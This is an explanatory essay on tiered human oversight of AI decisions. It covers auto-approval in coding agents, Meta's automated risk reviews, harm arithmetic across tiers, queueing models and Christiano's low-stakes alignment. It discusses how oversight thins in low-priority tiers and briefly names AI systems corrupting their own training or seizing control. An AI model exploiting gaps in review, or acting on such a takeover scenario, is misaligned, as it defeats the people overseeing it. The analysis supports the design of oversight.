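# Tiered oversight of AI decisions and the harm left in low-priority cases

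## What tiered oversight is, and what would count as underprotecting minor cases

Tiered oversight means sorting decisions by how much harm a mistake would do, and checking some groups more closely than others. Hospitals, tax offices and courts did this long before computers made any of the decisions. Organisations that now use AI systems to make large numbers of decisions often do the same, with people looking closely at the few cases that seem important and briefly or never at the many that seem minor.

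A hypothetical housing association receives 1,000 repair requests a week. Software reads each request and picks a response, such as sending a plumber, ordering a part or emailing the tenant some advice. Inspectors have fifty hours a week to check those responses. The association tells them to look the same day at any request that mentions gas, fire or a loss of heating, to phone tenants who report leaks, and to leave damp patches, sticking doors and dripping taps to the software.

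Each of those groups is a tier, a class of cases that receive the same amount of review because their estimated stakes are similar. The stakes are how much harm would follow if a decision were wrong, including harm to the people it affects, regardless of how likely the decision is to be wrong. A gas leak would have high stakes even if the software handled gas leaks almost perfectly. The damp patches and dripping taps make up the low tier, which the association judges least important and which gets the least review, the longest wait or no review at all.

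The association sorts cases by estimating their stakes before anyone has looked closely at them. A damp patch in the bedroom of a child with severe asthma is more dangerous than most damp patches. Leaving it in the low tier is undertriage, which means placing a case in a lower tier than its true stakes warrant. Overtriage means placing a case too high, as when an inspector rushes to a smell of gas that turns out to be fresh paint, and another flat goes without that hour of inspection. Both terms come from emergency medicine, but the mistakes occur wherever people sort cases by priority. Residual harm is the harm that remains after review. Some of it occurs in the top tier, because inspectors miss things too.

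### How a low tier gets less

The association can give its low tier less oversight in several ways, which cause different kinds of harm. If it makes those tenants wait longer, an inspector eventually comes, and the harm is whatever the damp does in the meantime. If it does a shallower check, such as looking at a photograph instead of visiting, it catches some errors and misses others. If it does no check, the software's first answer stands. The association can also act only after a complaint, which works if the tenant can tell that the response was wrong, knows whom to ring and has the energy to do it. A family that received an email about opening the windows may have no idea that a pipe is leaking behind the plaster.

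"No check" is also ambiguous. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can stop or change a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor a system's performance over many cases and retrain it when it drifts. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is exercising real-time oversight. Cases that nobody checks individually may still be counted in the aggregate figures and so help later patients, but that doesn't help the patient whose report was wrong.

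### Tiering in AI deployments

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, making many small decisions that someone could check. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine. When a task requires a step outside the sandbox, a second AI system receives the planned action and its recent context. In the setup described in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this second system can approve low-risk actions without interrupting the user, and high-risk ones too if the user has given enough authority. Anthropic has made a comparable automatic mode the default on several plans for its agent, Claude Code.

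Tiered oversight is also applied to posts, scans and paperwork. Meta uses language models to clear its moderators' queues of posts that almost certainly break no rules. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, one radiologist instead of two read each scan that an AI system had scored as low risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives an example from drug trials in which an AI system processes most reports of non-serious side effects alone. It flags a report for a person if the coding does not match, if the side effect may be serious after all, or if it cannot interpret the report. A weakness of this design is that it relies on the same system that may have misread a report to detect the problem.

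Meta has applied tiering to its own product decisions. For years, its staff had to assess changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of toxic content, and approve them before launch. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team would then verify that it had met the requirements. The team would also decide whether a project needed manual review, either because it involved new risks or because the team wanted more feedback.

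Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the decisions no person had assessed. But according to the same documents, the company was considering automated review for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent and false content, which few would call minor. The people who supply the risk estimates may also get them wrong. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. Meta also judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, which gives a team in a hurry a reason to describe its project as routine, so the sorting errors would probably lean towards undertriage. EPIC's *Does Meta Care About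 User Safety?* objects that an assessor has to understand who will use a product and whom it will affect, which a description of the technology does not supply.

By March 2026, AI was at the centre of the programme. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, reports tens of thousands of reviews a year. AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and high-impact problems. Manual processes are to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti does not say how many first passes experts check. Neither account reports how many harms got through under the old procedure or the new one, so Meta's case shows that tiering happens at scale but not how it affects users.

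The European Union's AI Act also sorts by risk, but it sorts whole systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels: unacceptable risk, which the law bans; high risk, which includes software for sorting job applications, scoring exams or scoring credit; limited risk; and minimal or no risk. The EU amended the Act in 2026. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 December 2027 as the date when rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act start to apply, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. A system's legal class does not determine how closely anyone reviews a particular case within it. An employer could use a CV sorter, which the law classes as high-risk, and have staff read only the applications near the cut-off. Applicants far below the cut-off would then be in the low tier of a high-risk system. This sorting of cases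 within one deployment may leave minor cases underprotected.

### The case for tiering

Attention is limited. If the housing association divides its fifty hours equally among 1,000 requests, each gets three minutes, which is barely enough to read the tenant's message. In the same time, it could make fifty proper visits.

People who have to check everything also tend to stop checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure is consistent with people clicking out of habit, but it is equally consistent with nearly all the prompts being harmless, and Anthropic grants that most of them probably were. The share of harmful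 prompts that users approved would be better evidence.

The strain gets worse as the number of systems grows. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), says that when agents interact, oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. Giving every decision equal review under those conditions can produce what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Review also takes time, which matters in an emergency, and Kandikatla and Radeljić give this as another reason for oversight in proportion to the risk.

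All of this assumes that the time saved on minor cases goes to serious ones, but it may not. Meta said in 2025 that machine screening freed its moderators for posts more likely to break the rules. A year later, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of the company's content review and that Meta planned to replace most of its human reviewers. An organisation that stops checking minor cases and keeps the savings may have good business reasons, but the argument from limited attention does not justify that choice.

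American constitutional law has a test for how much checking a class of decisions should get, and it came from a dispute over this kind of economizing. In 1972 a state agency concluded from a questionnaire, a doctor's report and a psychiatric consultant's report that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled. The Social Security Administration told him that his benefits would stop. He could ask for reconsideration and then a hearing, but the payments would end first, and he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before they did. The Supreme Court had given welfare recipients that right in 1970, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

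The Court refused to require a hearing before disability benefits were cut off. Powell (1976), writing for the majority in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure, the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Disabled workers had a weaker claim than people on welfare. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so a worker who loses them for a while may have something else to live on. The decision also depends mostly on medical reports, which are easier to judge on paper than a witness's honesty. And the money for hearings for everyone might, in Powell's phrase, "come out of the pockets of the deserving". In effect the Court approved two tiers, with a hearing before the cut-off for welfare, and a paper review first and a hearing later for disability.

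Powell acknowledged that someone who lost benefits wrongly would wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing, and that the hardship "may be significant". But in his view, procedural rules depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Justice Brennan's dissent described what had reportedly happened to Eldridge in the meantime. The lender foreclosed on the family home, the family lost its furniture, and Eldridge, his wife and their children slept in one bed. The back pay owed to a worker who finally wins his case would not have reversed the foreclosure. Powell may have been right about disabled workers on average but wrong about Eldridge, which is a risk whenever cases are sorted by class.

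The test binds governments, not companies, and it sets a legal minimum, which may be far from the best use of inspectors' time. It is still a good list of what anyone designing tiers has to estimate.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who complains that tiering neglects minor cases might mean any of three things.

One claim is that most of the residual harm lies in the low tier. This can be true simply because most cases are there. If 900 of the 1,000 repair requests are in the low tier, much of what goes wrong will probably go wrong there. To establish the claim, someone has to count harm in every tier, which means examining a random sample of the cases that nobody would otherwise have reviewed. Ordinary review records are not enough because they give true outcomes only for the cases that reviewers chose to look at, a gap that researchers call selective labels.

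Complaints and appeals fill the gap badly. In *Mathews*, the two sides cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% for reconsideration decisions that people appealed. The rate among appeals leaves out people who gave up, and the overall rate treats their cases as correctly decided. Powell also distrusted both rates because claimants could add new evidence as they went, and doctors carried out fresh examinations in roughly 30% to 40% of appealed cases. A reversal therefore did not necessarily mean that the agency had misjudged the file it had.

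A different claim is that low-tier cases fare worse than they would if the organisation spent the same effort another way. This is a causal claim, so a count of harm under a single arrangement cannot support it, however lopsided the count. Testing it requires comparing two ways of spending the same hours on similar cases, ideally with cases assigned at random. Comparing the low tier with the high tier does not work because they contain different cases. A before-and-after comparison at a company like Meta does not work either, because the amount of human review changed along with how the company allocated it. The alternative arrangement could be equal review of every case, random spot checks, or a floor, meaning a minimum amount of review for every case.

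The comparison also has to cover both tiers. If inspections do any good, moving an hour from gas leaks to damp patches will help the tenants with damp, and that alone is no criticism of tiering. Tiering is open to criticism when the move lowers the total harm, or when it helps the low tier a good deal and does the high tier very little harm. So the low tier can hold most of the residual harm even when the association is already using its fifty hours as well as possible. Its tenants can also be underprotected when it holds only a small share of the harm, if a few quick checks would remove that share.

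The remaining claim is that the resulting distribution is unfair. This depends partly on who bears the errors and whether the same people bear them repeatedly. Suppose the software rates short messages as minor, and tenants who write in a second language send short messages. Mistakes would then accumulate for those tenants year after year, even under the arrangement with the lowest total. Figures by group and over time could reveal the pattern, but whether it is unfair also depends on what the association owes each tenant, which figures cannot settle. Brennan's dissent rested partly on a view about what people are owed. Congress had provided disability benefits without requiring anyone to prove need. Brennan took this to mean that Congress had presumed the need, so the Court should not have discounted it on the ground that most disabled workers would probably get by.

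## The arithmetic of harm across tiers

The same set of figures can put most of the residual harm in the low tier and also show that reviewers should stay where they are. Residual harm in a tier is the product of four numbers:

residual harm = number of cases × error rate × harm per error × share of errors missed

Suppose an organisation's software makes a million decisions a year. The organisation puts 10,000 of them in the high tier, where the software is wrong 5% of the time and each error does 100 units of harm. (A unit could be a day of illness or £10 of loss, as long as it means the same in both tiers.) Reviewers check all of these cases and catch 90% of the errors. Nobody reviews the other 990,000, where the software is wrong 1% of the time and each error does 2 units of harm.

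| | High tier | Low tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Harm per error | 100 | 2 |
| Share of errors missed | 10% | 100% |
| Residual harm | 5,000 | 19,800 |

The low tier holds 80% of the residual harm. Suppose the organisation moves all 10,000 reviews from the high tier to randomly chosen low-tier cases. Those cases contain about 100 errors, and the reviewers catch 90 of them, preventing 180 units of harm. In the high tier, the same number of reviews was preventing 45,000 units. An average high-tier review therefore prevents 250 times as much harm as an average low-tier review (4.5 units compared with 0.018).

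That comparison assumes both kinds of review take equally long. If a high-tier review takes 25 minutes, a low-tier check would have to catch the same share of errors in six seconds to be as good a use of time. An automated check might manage that, but a person probably wouldn't.

### Cases in the wrong tier

So far we have assumed that every case is in the right tier. Suppose instead that 0.5% of the low tier, or 4,950 cases, have the error rate and harms of the high tier. They add 24,750 units of harm, more than the other 985,050 low-tier cases combined.

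Because the low tier is so large, a tiny rate of undertriage within it can leave a large share of serious cases without review. If 99.5% of the low tier belongs there and all 10,000 high-tier cases are also in the right place, there are 14,950 serious cases altogether. The 4,950 in the low tier, about a third of the total, get no review.

Even so, random review of the low tier remains a poor use of time, because 199 of every 200 cases in it are minor. Moving the 10,000 reviews there would now prevent about 400 units of harm, still less than 1% of the harm it would allow in the high tier. Most of the gain would come from better sorting, because if the organisation could pick out the 4,950 misplaced cases, reviewing them alone would prevent about 22,000 units.

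### Dividing review time when returns diminish

Reviewers can give a case a partial review. They tend to find obvious errors early and subtle ones slowly, so the last minute on a serious case may prevent less harm than the first minute on a minor one. The organisation should move minutes between cases until no move would prevent more harm. At that point, the last minute prevents the same amount of harm on every case that gets any review, and a first minute on any other case would prevent no more than that.

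A common way to model diminishing returns is to assume that e minutes of review catch a share 1 − exp(−ke) of errors, where k measures how quickly errors come to light. If k is 0.1, the first minute catches about 10% of errors and 23 minutes catch 90%. Let h be a case's expected harm without review, which is its error rate times the harm per error. That makes h equal to 5 units in the high tier and 0.02 in the low tier. Review then prevents h(1 − exp(−ke)), and one more minute prevents about kh × exp(−ke). Setting that last quantity equal to the same value, λ, for every reviewed case gives

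e = (1/k) × ln(kh/λ)

as long as kh is greater than λ. Otherwise e is zero. The budget determines λ, which rises as hours get scarcer.

Review time therefore grows with the logarithm of expected harm. If 10,000 high-tier cases get 23 minutes each, λ is 0.05 and the cutoff falls at an expected harm of 0.5 units. A case with ten times the expected harm of a high-tier case should get 46 minutes. Allocating time in proportion to expected harm would give it 230 minutes, but 46 minutes is enough to catch 99% of errors.

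The first minute spent on an ordinary low-tier case prevents 0.002 units of harm, 1/25 as much as the last minute spent on a high-tier case. The low tier should get no review time until high-tier reviews last about 55 minutes, which would take 2.4 times as many hours. At that point, 200 units of harm would remain in the high tier. Even with perfect sorting and the best allocation of review time, the low tier would account for 99% of the remaining harm.

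Under the formula, every case above the cutoff has the same expected residual harm, here 0.5 units, because longer review exactly offsets higher stakes. A genuinely minor case carries only 0.02 units with no review, so the person affected is better off than someone in the high tier. An undertriaged case carries 5 units, ten times what it would carry in the right tier. On these assumptions, people whose cases the organisation has misjudged have the strongest complaint about tiering.

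This rule comes from hunting submarines. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, traces it to a US Navy research group in the Second World War and to the mathematician B.O. Koopman. Suppose a submarine is in one of two areas, and the searchers think the first is nine times as likely. They should search only the first until their failure to find the submarine there makes the two areas equally likely, and then divide any further effort equally. An earlier paper by Hong, *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), describes the general procedure, in which searchers put effort wherever the return is highest and gradually accept lower returns until the budget runs out. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems and compares it to "water-filling", Claude Shannon's method for dividing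 a transmitter's power among channels of different quality.

The quality of the searchers' plan depends on how accurately they estimate where the target is. Hong gives an example in which they think the target has a two-thirds chance of being in the first area, and it is there. A plan that favours that area more than the recommended plan does looks worse by their estimates but has a better chance of finding the target. They could be sure of choosing the best plan only if they already knew where the target was. Hong also proves that with unlimited effort the recommended plan almost certainly finds the target, provided the searchers have not ruled out its true location. An organisation with a fixed budget can't rely on that, because a serious case it puts below the cutoff gets no review, however many years the system runs.

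The value of a review also depends on whether the reviewer can fix what is wrong. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score an AI-written answer by multiplying its chance of being wrong, how easily someone could correct it and how much the error matters, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them deliberately wrong, with room to review 144. Nearly all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by the full score or by the chance of error alone. However, the full score selected about 102 errors that the available evidence could correct, compared with about 43 when ranking by the chance of error alone.

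Park and colleagues broke down one run of the fuller score by type of error and found that all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding had missed the cutoff for review, because they were hard to correct. The researchers had rated these errors as twice as serious as a wrong number. Weighted by severity, more error went unreviewed than under the simpler ranking. The experiment shows that a sensible-looking formula can leave a whole class of serious errors unreviewed. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers planted the errors and set the scores for severity and ease of correction themselves.

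Targeting may also gain little when an organisation has to learn which cases need checking. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tested a method that learns where AI predictions are unreliable and sends more human checks there. The method matched the accuracy of equal checking with up to 22.7% fewer human labels on synthetic data, but only up to 4.5% fewer on a real survey with 68 tasks. The study measured statistical accuracy rather than harm, but the smaller figure is a reason not to assume that targeting is always better by a factor of 250.

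### When a small floor pays

Suppose the organisation sets a floor of ten seconds of review for every low-tier case. This uses 2,750 hours, or 72% of its review time. If reviewers find errors at the same rate as before, the floor prevents about 330 units of harm when the sorting is perfect, and about 730 when 0.5% of the low tier is undertriaged. But it also cuts high-tier reviews from 23 minutes to under seven, which adds about 21,000 units of harm.

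A floor reduces total harm when the first seconds spent on a minor case prevent more harm than the last seconds spent on a serious one. This could happen if errors in minor cases are very easy to spot. In the example, reviewers would have to find them more than 25 times as fast, catching over 90% in one minute. It could also happen if the high tier already gets so much review that the last minutes prevent almost no harm, or if a machine can do the check without using reviewers' time.

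A quick check can also be worthwhile even if it only finds misplaced cases and corrects nothing itself. Suppose an automated second look flags 1% of the low tier, including half of the 4,950 undertriaged cases. A quarter of the flagged cases are serious, and the flagged cases have an average expected harm of about 1.3 units, well above the cutoff of 0.5. The best division of the same hours gives each flagged case nearly five minutes and cuts high-tier reviews to about 18 minutes. Total harm falls by about 1,700 units, or only 3 or 4%, but this justifies taking time from the high tier, which random review of the low tier did not.

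Reviewers also make mistakes. If they reviewed all 990,000 low-tier cases, catching 90% of the errors but wrongly changing 1% of the correct decisions, they would prevent 17,820 units of harm and cause 19,602. This assumes that a wrong correction does as much harm as an original error. In the high tier, the same reviewers would prevent far more harm than they caused, because errors are more common there.

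Reviewers may make worse decisions when they have more cases to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models people who approve or reject the actions of AI agents and who tire as requests accumulate. In that model, a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. The results come from applying the model to scored actions, not from an experiment on tired people. The study also found that reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. If careful people disagree that much, reviewers who glance at each case for ten seconds will probably overturn some correct decisions.

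### The prevention paradox

Epidemiologists have argued since the 1980s about a problem with the same arithmetic, which Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, called the prevention paradox. He described it in 1981 and developed the argument in a 1985 paper, "Sick individuals and sick populations". Many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. Older mothers, for example, are more likely to have a baby with Down syndrome, but where most women have children young, most babies with the condition have younger mothers. The paradox is that a measure can greatly benefit a population and still offer "little to each participating individual", in Rose's words as quoted in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*.

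Rose distinguished a high-risk strategy, which finds and treats the people in most danger, from a population strategy, which lowers everyone's risk a little. He favoured using both but thought medicine neglected the population strategy. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* cites Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats and Finland's halving of the salt in processed food as population measures that worked, and neither required a doctor to see each citizen.

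Rose's argument is therefore a poor case for reviewing every minor decision, which is more like giving everyone in the country a medical appointment. It better supports improving the software, which is closer to taking salt out of bread. In the original example, cutting the low-tier error rate from 1% to 0.75% would prevent 4,950 units of harm a year, almost as much as catching every error that high-tier reviewers still miss.

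The main objection to Rose is that risk may be much more concentrated than he supposed. He compared a population strategy with treating people who had high cholesterol, but cholesterol alone is a crude guide to who will die of heart disease. Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006), in *Revisiting Rose*, used a survey of 6,760 Canadian adults to compare three strategies over ten years. Lowering everyone's cholesterol by 2% would prevent 5,160 deaths. Giving cholesterol-lowering drugs (statins) to the 11% of people with high cholesterol would prevent 15,500. Giving them to the 13% at highest risk, judged by cholesterol, age, smoking, blood pressure and other factors, would prevent 35,800. Two-thirds of this last group would have gone untreated under the second strategy because their cholesterol was below its threshold.

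With the better risk score, over half of Canadians had less than a 0.1% chance of dying of heart disease in ten years, and that group accounted for only 0.5% of the deaths, so the low tier contained little of the harm. But the two drug figures are based on everyone taking the pills. If only 16% did, the best-targeted strategy would prevent no more deaths than the 2% cut. Manuel and colleagues therefore declined to call any strategy the best and recommended combining targeted treatment with population measures for people at moderate risk.

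The choice also depends on what is practical. *A Markov chain model for studying suicide dynamics* found that slightly lowering the risk of suicide across the healthy population would prevent more deaths than lowering it among people with mental illness. It adds that this holds in practice only if the healthy population's risk is at least as easy to reduce. *The High-benefit Approach* points out that people at the highest risk may not respond to treatment, so ranking people by risk can miss those who would benefit most. The hard-to-correct answers in Park and colleagues' experiment are a similar case.

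Rose saw drawbacks in treating everyone. According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, he called the balance of benefit and risk "worrisome", because everyone is exposed to the side effects while few stand to gain. In AI oversight, one such side effect is that reviewers overturn correct decisions. Rose also expected people to have little motivation to take part. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* argues that money and political attention tend to go to high-risk individuals partly because helping them is intuitively attractive. An organisation may favour its top tier for the same reason, regardless of how harm is distributed across the tiers.

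The philosopher Stephen John thinks that intuition deserves some respect. His paper *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes an epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose and then complained that a friend had been fined for driving "just over 80" when the police could have been chasing boy racers. John thinks there are ethical reasons both to help the people in most danger and to do the most good overall, and that these sometimes conflict. When they do, an organisation could have a reason to put its most serious cases first even if spreading its effort would prevent slightly more harm.

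### Small errors that repeat

Adding up harm case by case works best when errors are independent, but errors by a single AI system often aren't. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) notes that AI errors are correlated across cases, unlike people's idiosyncratic errors, and that exposure to AI errors grows as the review budget shrinks.

Correlated errors can make one year much worse without changing the long-run average. If the software in the worked example errs independently on 1% of low-tier cases, it makes about 9,900 errors a year, and almost never fewer than 9,600 or more than 10,200. Suppose instead that it usually makes no errors, but each year there is a 1% chance of an update that makes it wrong about every low-tier case. The long-run average is still 9,900 errors a year, but a year with such an update has 990,000 errors, which cause 1.98 million units of harm instead of 19,800.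 An assessor who looks at one decision at a time sees a 1% chance of losing 2 units with either system, and puts both in the same tier.

Errors can also affect the same person repeatedly. Suppose a tenant of the housing association reports a damp patch five times in one winter, and each time the software sends the email about opening the windows. One email wastes a few days, but five leave a family with a leaking pipe until spring. Five errors can do far more than five times the harm of one, and when they do, no single figure for harm per error is right. If the software makes the mistake because of how this tenant writes, it will probably be wrong the next time too, whereas if its errors were independent, the family would have a good chance of a correct answer on the second try.

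Shared errors do have one advantage, since discovering one can lead to a repair that fixes them all. Suppose one fault causes all 9,900 low-tier errors. Reviewing 300 random low-tier cases gives about a 93% chance of catching at least one error, and taking those reviews from the high tier allows about 1,350 more units of harm there. Repairing the fault would prevent 19,800 units of harm every year. Random review is a hopeless way to correct individual cases, but it can be an excellent way to find faults, provided that someone recognises the error and repairs the system.

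### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, included a similar condition in his definition of a low-stakes setting in the 2021 essay *Low stakes alignment*. He wanted to isolate the part of the alignment problem that involves finding a good objective to train an AI system on, so he imagined a setting in which people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. The period has to be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases corrects it before the losses become large.

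Christiano also states this as a formula. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with one that always acts as it should, to be at most a constant times ρL√T. Here T is the total number of decisions, ρ is the most that any one decision can change expected utility if the system behaves well from then on, and L is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions (Christiano calls it k). Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system runs.

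The limit on harm depends heavily on the delay before correction. For the 990,000 low-tier decisions, with ρ equal to 2 units and the constant equal to 1, the limit is about 19,900 units if correction takes effect after ten decisions. If it takes 1,000 decisions, the limit is 1.99 million units, slightly more than the harm from getting every decision wrong, so it guarantees nothing. Undertriage also raises the limit. If any of those decisions could do 100 units of harm, ρ is 100 and the limit is fifty times higher. Because ρ depends on what has already happened, it has to cover the tenant's fifth useless email as well as the first.

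A mathematical guarantee of this form exists for simpler kinds of learning system. Christiano argues only that something like it is reasonable to expect for neural networks. His argument also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, which he accepts nobody will have. It further assumes that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people.

Whether stakes are low in this sense depends on the whole arrangement, including how fast people notice and correct errors. Organisations assign decisions to a low tier by judging each one separately, so a tier can be full of decisions worth 2 units each and still not meet Christiano's condition. If nobody checks those cases or learns their outcomes, L has no upper limit. Systemic oversight, as Gaube and colleagues call it, could supply the missing feedback, but only if the data reveal the errors. Christiano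 warns that even where every decision is small, things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand. The housing association might look at its figures every week and still miss the leak if its software marks a request as closed whenever it sends an email.

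## Queueing models of how long low-priority cases wait

When an organisation delays its review of low-priority cases instead of reviewing them less thoroughly, the harm depends on how long the cases wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to estimate that wait.

Suppose one reviewer serves two queues and takes low-priority cases only when the high-priority queue is empty. Within each queue, the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. The reviewer finishes every review once it has begun, even if a high-priority case arrives during a low-priority one. Cobham's 1954 paper, *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, gave the average wait in this kind of line. Its example was a crowded communication channel on which urgent messages go ahead of routine ones.

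### Cobham's formulas

Let ρ₁ be the share of the reviewer's time that high-priority cases take up, which is the number arriving per minute times the average length of a review in minutes. Let ρ₂ be the same share for low-priority cases. Their sum, ρ, is the share of time the reviewer is busy. W₀ is the average time left on the review in progress when a new case arrives, counting zero if the reviewer is free. If cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, the average waits before a review begins are:

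First come, first served: W = W₀ / (1 − ρ)

High priority: W₁ = W₀ / (1 − ρ₁)

Low priority: W₂ = W₀ / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

A new high-priority case waits for the current review to end and then for the high-priority cases already in line, which together take an average of ρ₁W₁ minutes to review. So W₁ = W₀ + ρ₁W₁, which rearranges into the second formula. A low-priority case waits for everything already in both queues and for every high-priority case that arrives while it waits, so its average wait is W₁ / (1 − ρ).

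Suppose reviews average 10 minutes and the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, 20% on high-priority cases and 70% on low. Suppose review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are shorter than average and a few are much longer. A review in progress then has another 10 minutes to go on average, however long it has already taken, so W₀ is 0.9 × 10, or 9 minutes. Without tiers, cases wait 90 minutes on average. With tiers, high-priority cases wait about 11 minutes on average and low-priority cases about 113.

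An urgent case in the wrong queue therefore waits ten times as long as it would in the right one, and 23 minutes longer than it would with no tiers. The multiple depends only on ρ, the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. It equals 1 / (1 − ρ), which is two when the reviewer is busy 50% of the time.

If enough low-priority cases arrive to keep the reviewer busy 95% of the time, the average high-priority wait rises by less than a minute, to 11.9 minutes, while the low-priority wait roughly doubles, to 238 minutes. A manager who watched only the urgent cases would hardly notice the change. Above 100%, the formulas no longer apply because the low-priority queue keeps growing. If high-priority work needed 20% of the reviewer's time and low-priority work needed 85%, the backlog would grow by about 12 cases in every 40-hour week, and some people's cases would never be reviewed.

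### Kleinrock's conservation law

Changing the order of a queue moves waiting from some people to others. Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that a weighted total of the average waits is the same under a wide range of ordering rules. For two tiers, the law is

ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ = ρW₀ / (1 − ρ)

The right-hand side does not depend on the order in which cases are reviewed, so in the example it is 81 minutes with or without tiers. *On Kleinrock's Theorem*, a note by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, gives the conditions for this: no reviewer is idle while a case is waiting, the order does not affect when cases arrive or how long they take, and no reviewer interrupts one review to start another.

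Strict priority shortens the wait by 79 minutes for each high-priority case and lengthens it by 22.5 minutes for each low-priority case. There are three and a half times as many low-priority cases, so the gains and losses cancel out and the average wait over all cases stays at 90 minutes.

Low-priority cases account for 97% of the weighted waiting in this example, but putting urgent cases first reduces total harm as long as a minute's delay does more harm in an urgent case than in a low-priority one. This assumes that harm builds up steadily, that reviews take equally long in both tiers, and that cases are labelled correctly.

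### When the labels are wrong

Suppose 10% of urgent cases end up in the low-priority queue, and minor cases take their places so that the queues stay the same size. The average wait for urgent cases rises from 11 minutes to 21, still far below 90. The mislabelled 10% account for more than half of the total time that urgent cases spend waiting.

Sorting makes urgent cases wait longer on average only if it puts more than 78% of them in the low-priority queue. Random assignment would put 78% of them there, because that queue takes 78% of the work. Any sorting that beats chance therefore shortens the average wait for urgent cases. If no minor cases enter the high-priority queue by mistake, that average falls even when only a few urgent cases get there.

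The result holds fairly well if harm begins only after a certain delay. With no tiers, about 49% of cases in the example wait more than an hour, compared with fewer than 1% of correctly labelled urgent cases under strict priority. Even if every mislabelled urgent case waited that long, only about 11% of all urgent cases would wait more than an hour. People whose urgent cases are mislabelled are still worse off on average than they would be with no tiers, and they cannot tell that they are in the wrong queue.

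One remedy is to put uncertain cases in a middle queue. *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* (van der Zee and Theil, 1961) recommended a "mixed" group for cases whose chance of being urgent falls within a middle range. Cobham's formulas, extended to three queues, show that if the association moves the most doubtful seventh of its low-priority work into a middle queue, those cases wait 16 minutes instead of 113. The rest of the low tier waits 16 minutes longer, and the high tier waits no longer than before. The benefit depends on whether that seventh contains most of the misplaced urgent cases. Urgent cases that the software confidently rates as routine would stay in the lowest queue.

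Another remedy is to change the order of the queues. The usual rule gives priority to the class in which an hour's delay does the most harm relative to the average review time. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) replaces the harm assumed for each label with the average harm across the cases that actually receive it. Suppose an hour's delay does 100 units of harm to an urgent case, 4 to a moderate one and 1 to a minor one. If 5% of the cases labelled minor are really urgent, an hour's delay in that class does about 6 units of harm per case on average. The minor class should then go ahead of the moderate class, if the moderate labels are accurate and reviews take equally long.

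To apply this rule, an organisation has to know how many urgent cases are under each priority label. It can learn this from its own records if it eventually reviews every case. If it never reviews the low tier, it has the problem of selective labels, because it learns which cases were urgent only among those it reviews.

### AI-ordered worklists in radiology

Hospitals apply these ideas using software that moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such device in 2018 and had cleared more than 87 by late 2025. Patients whose scans are flagged can benefit greatly. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a hospital deployment that cut the median time to detect a brain haemorrhage from 512 minutes to 19. Reordering the list seems to matter more than alerting the radiologist. *Agentic artificial intelligence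 in radiology workflow* summarises a review of 38 studies, which found that software that reordered the list cut turnaround times by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed a notification.

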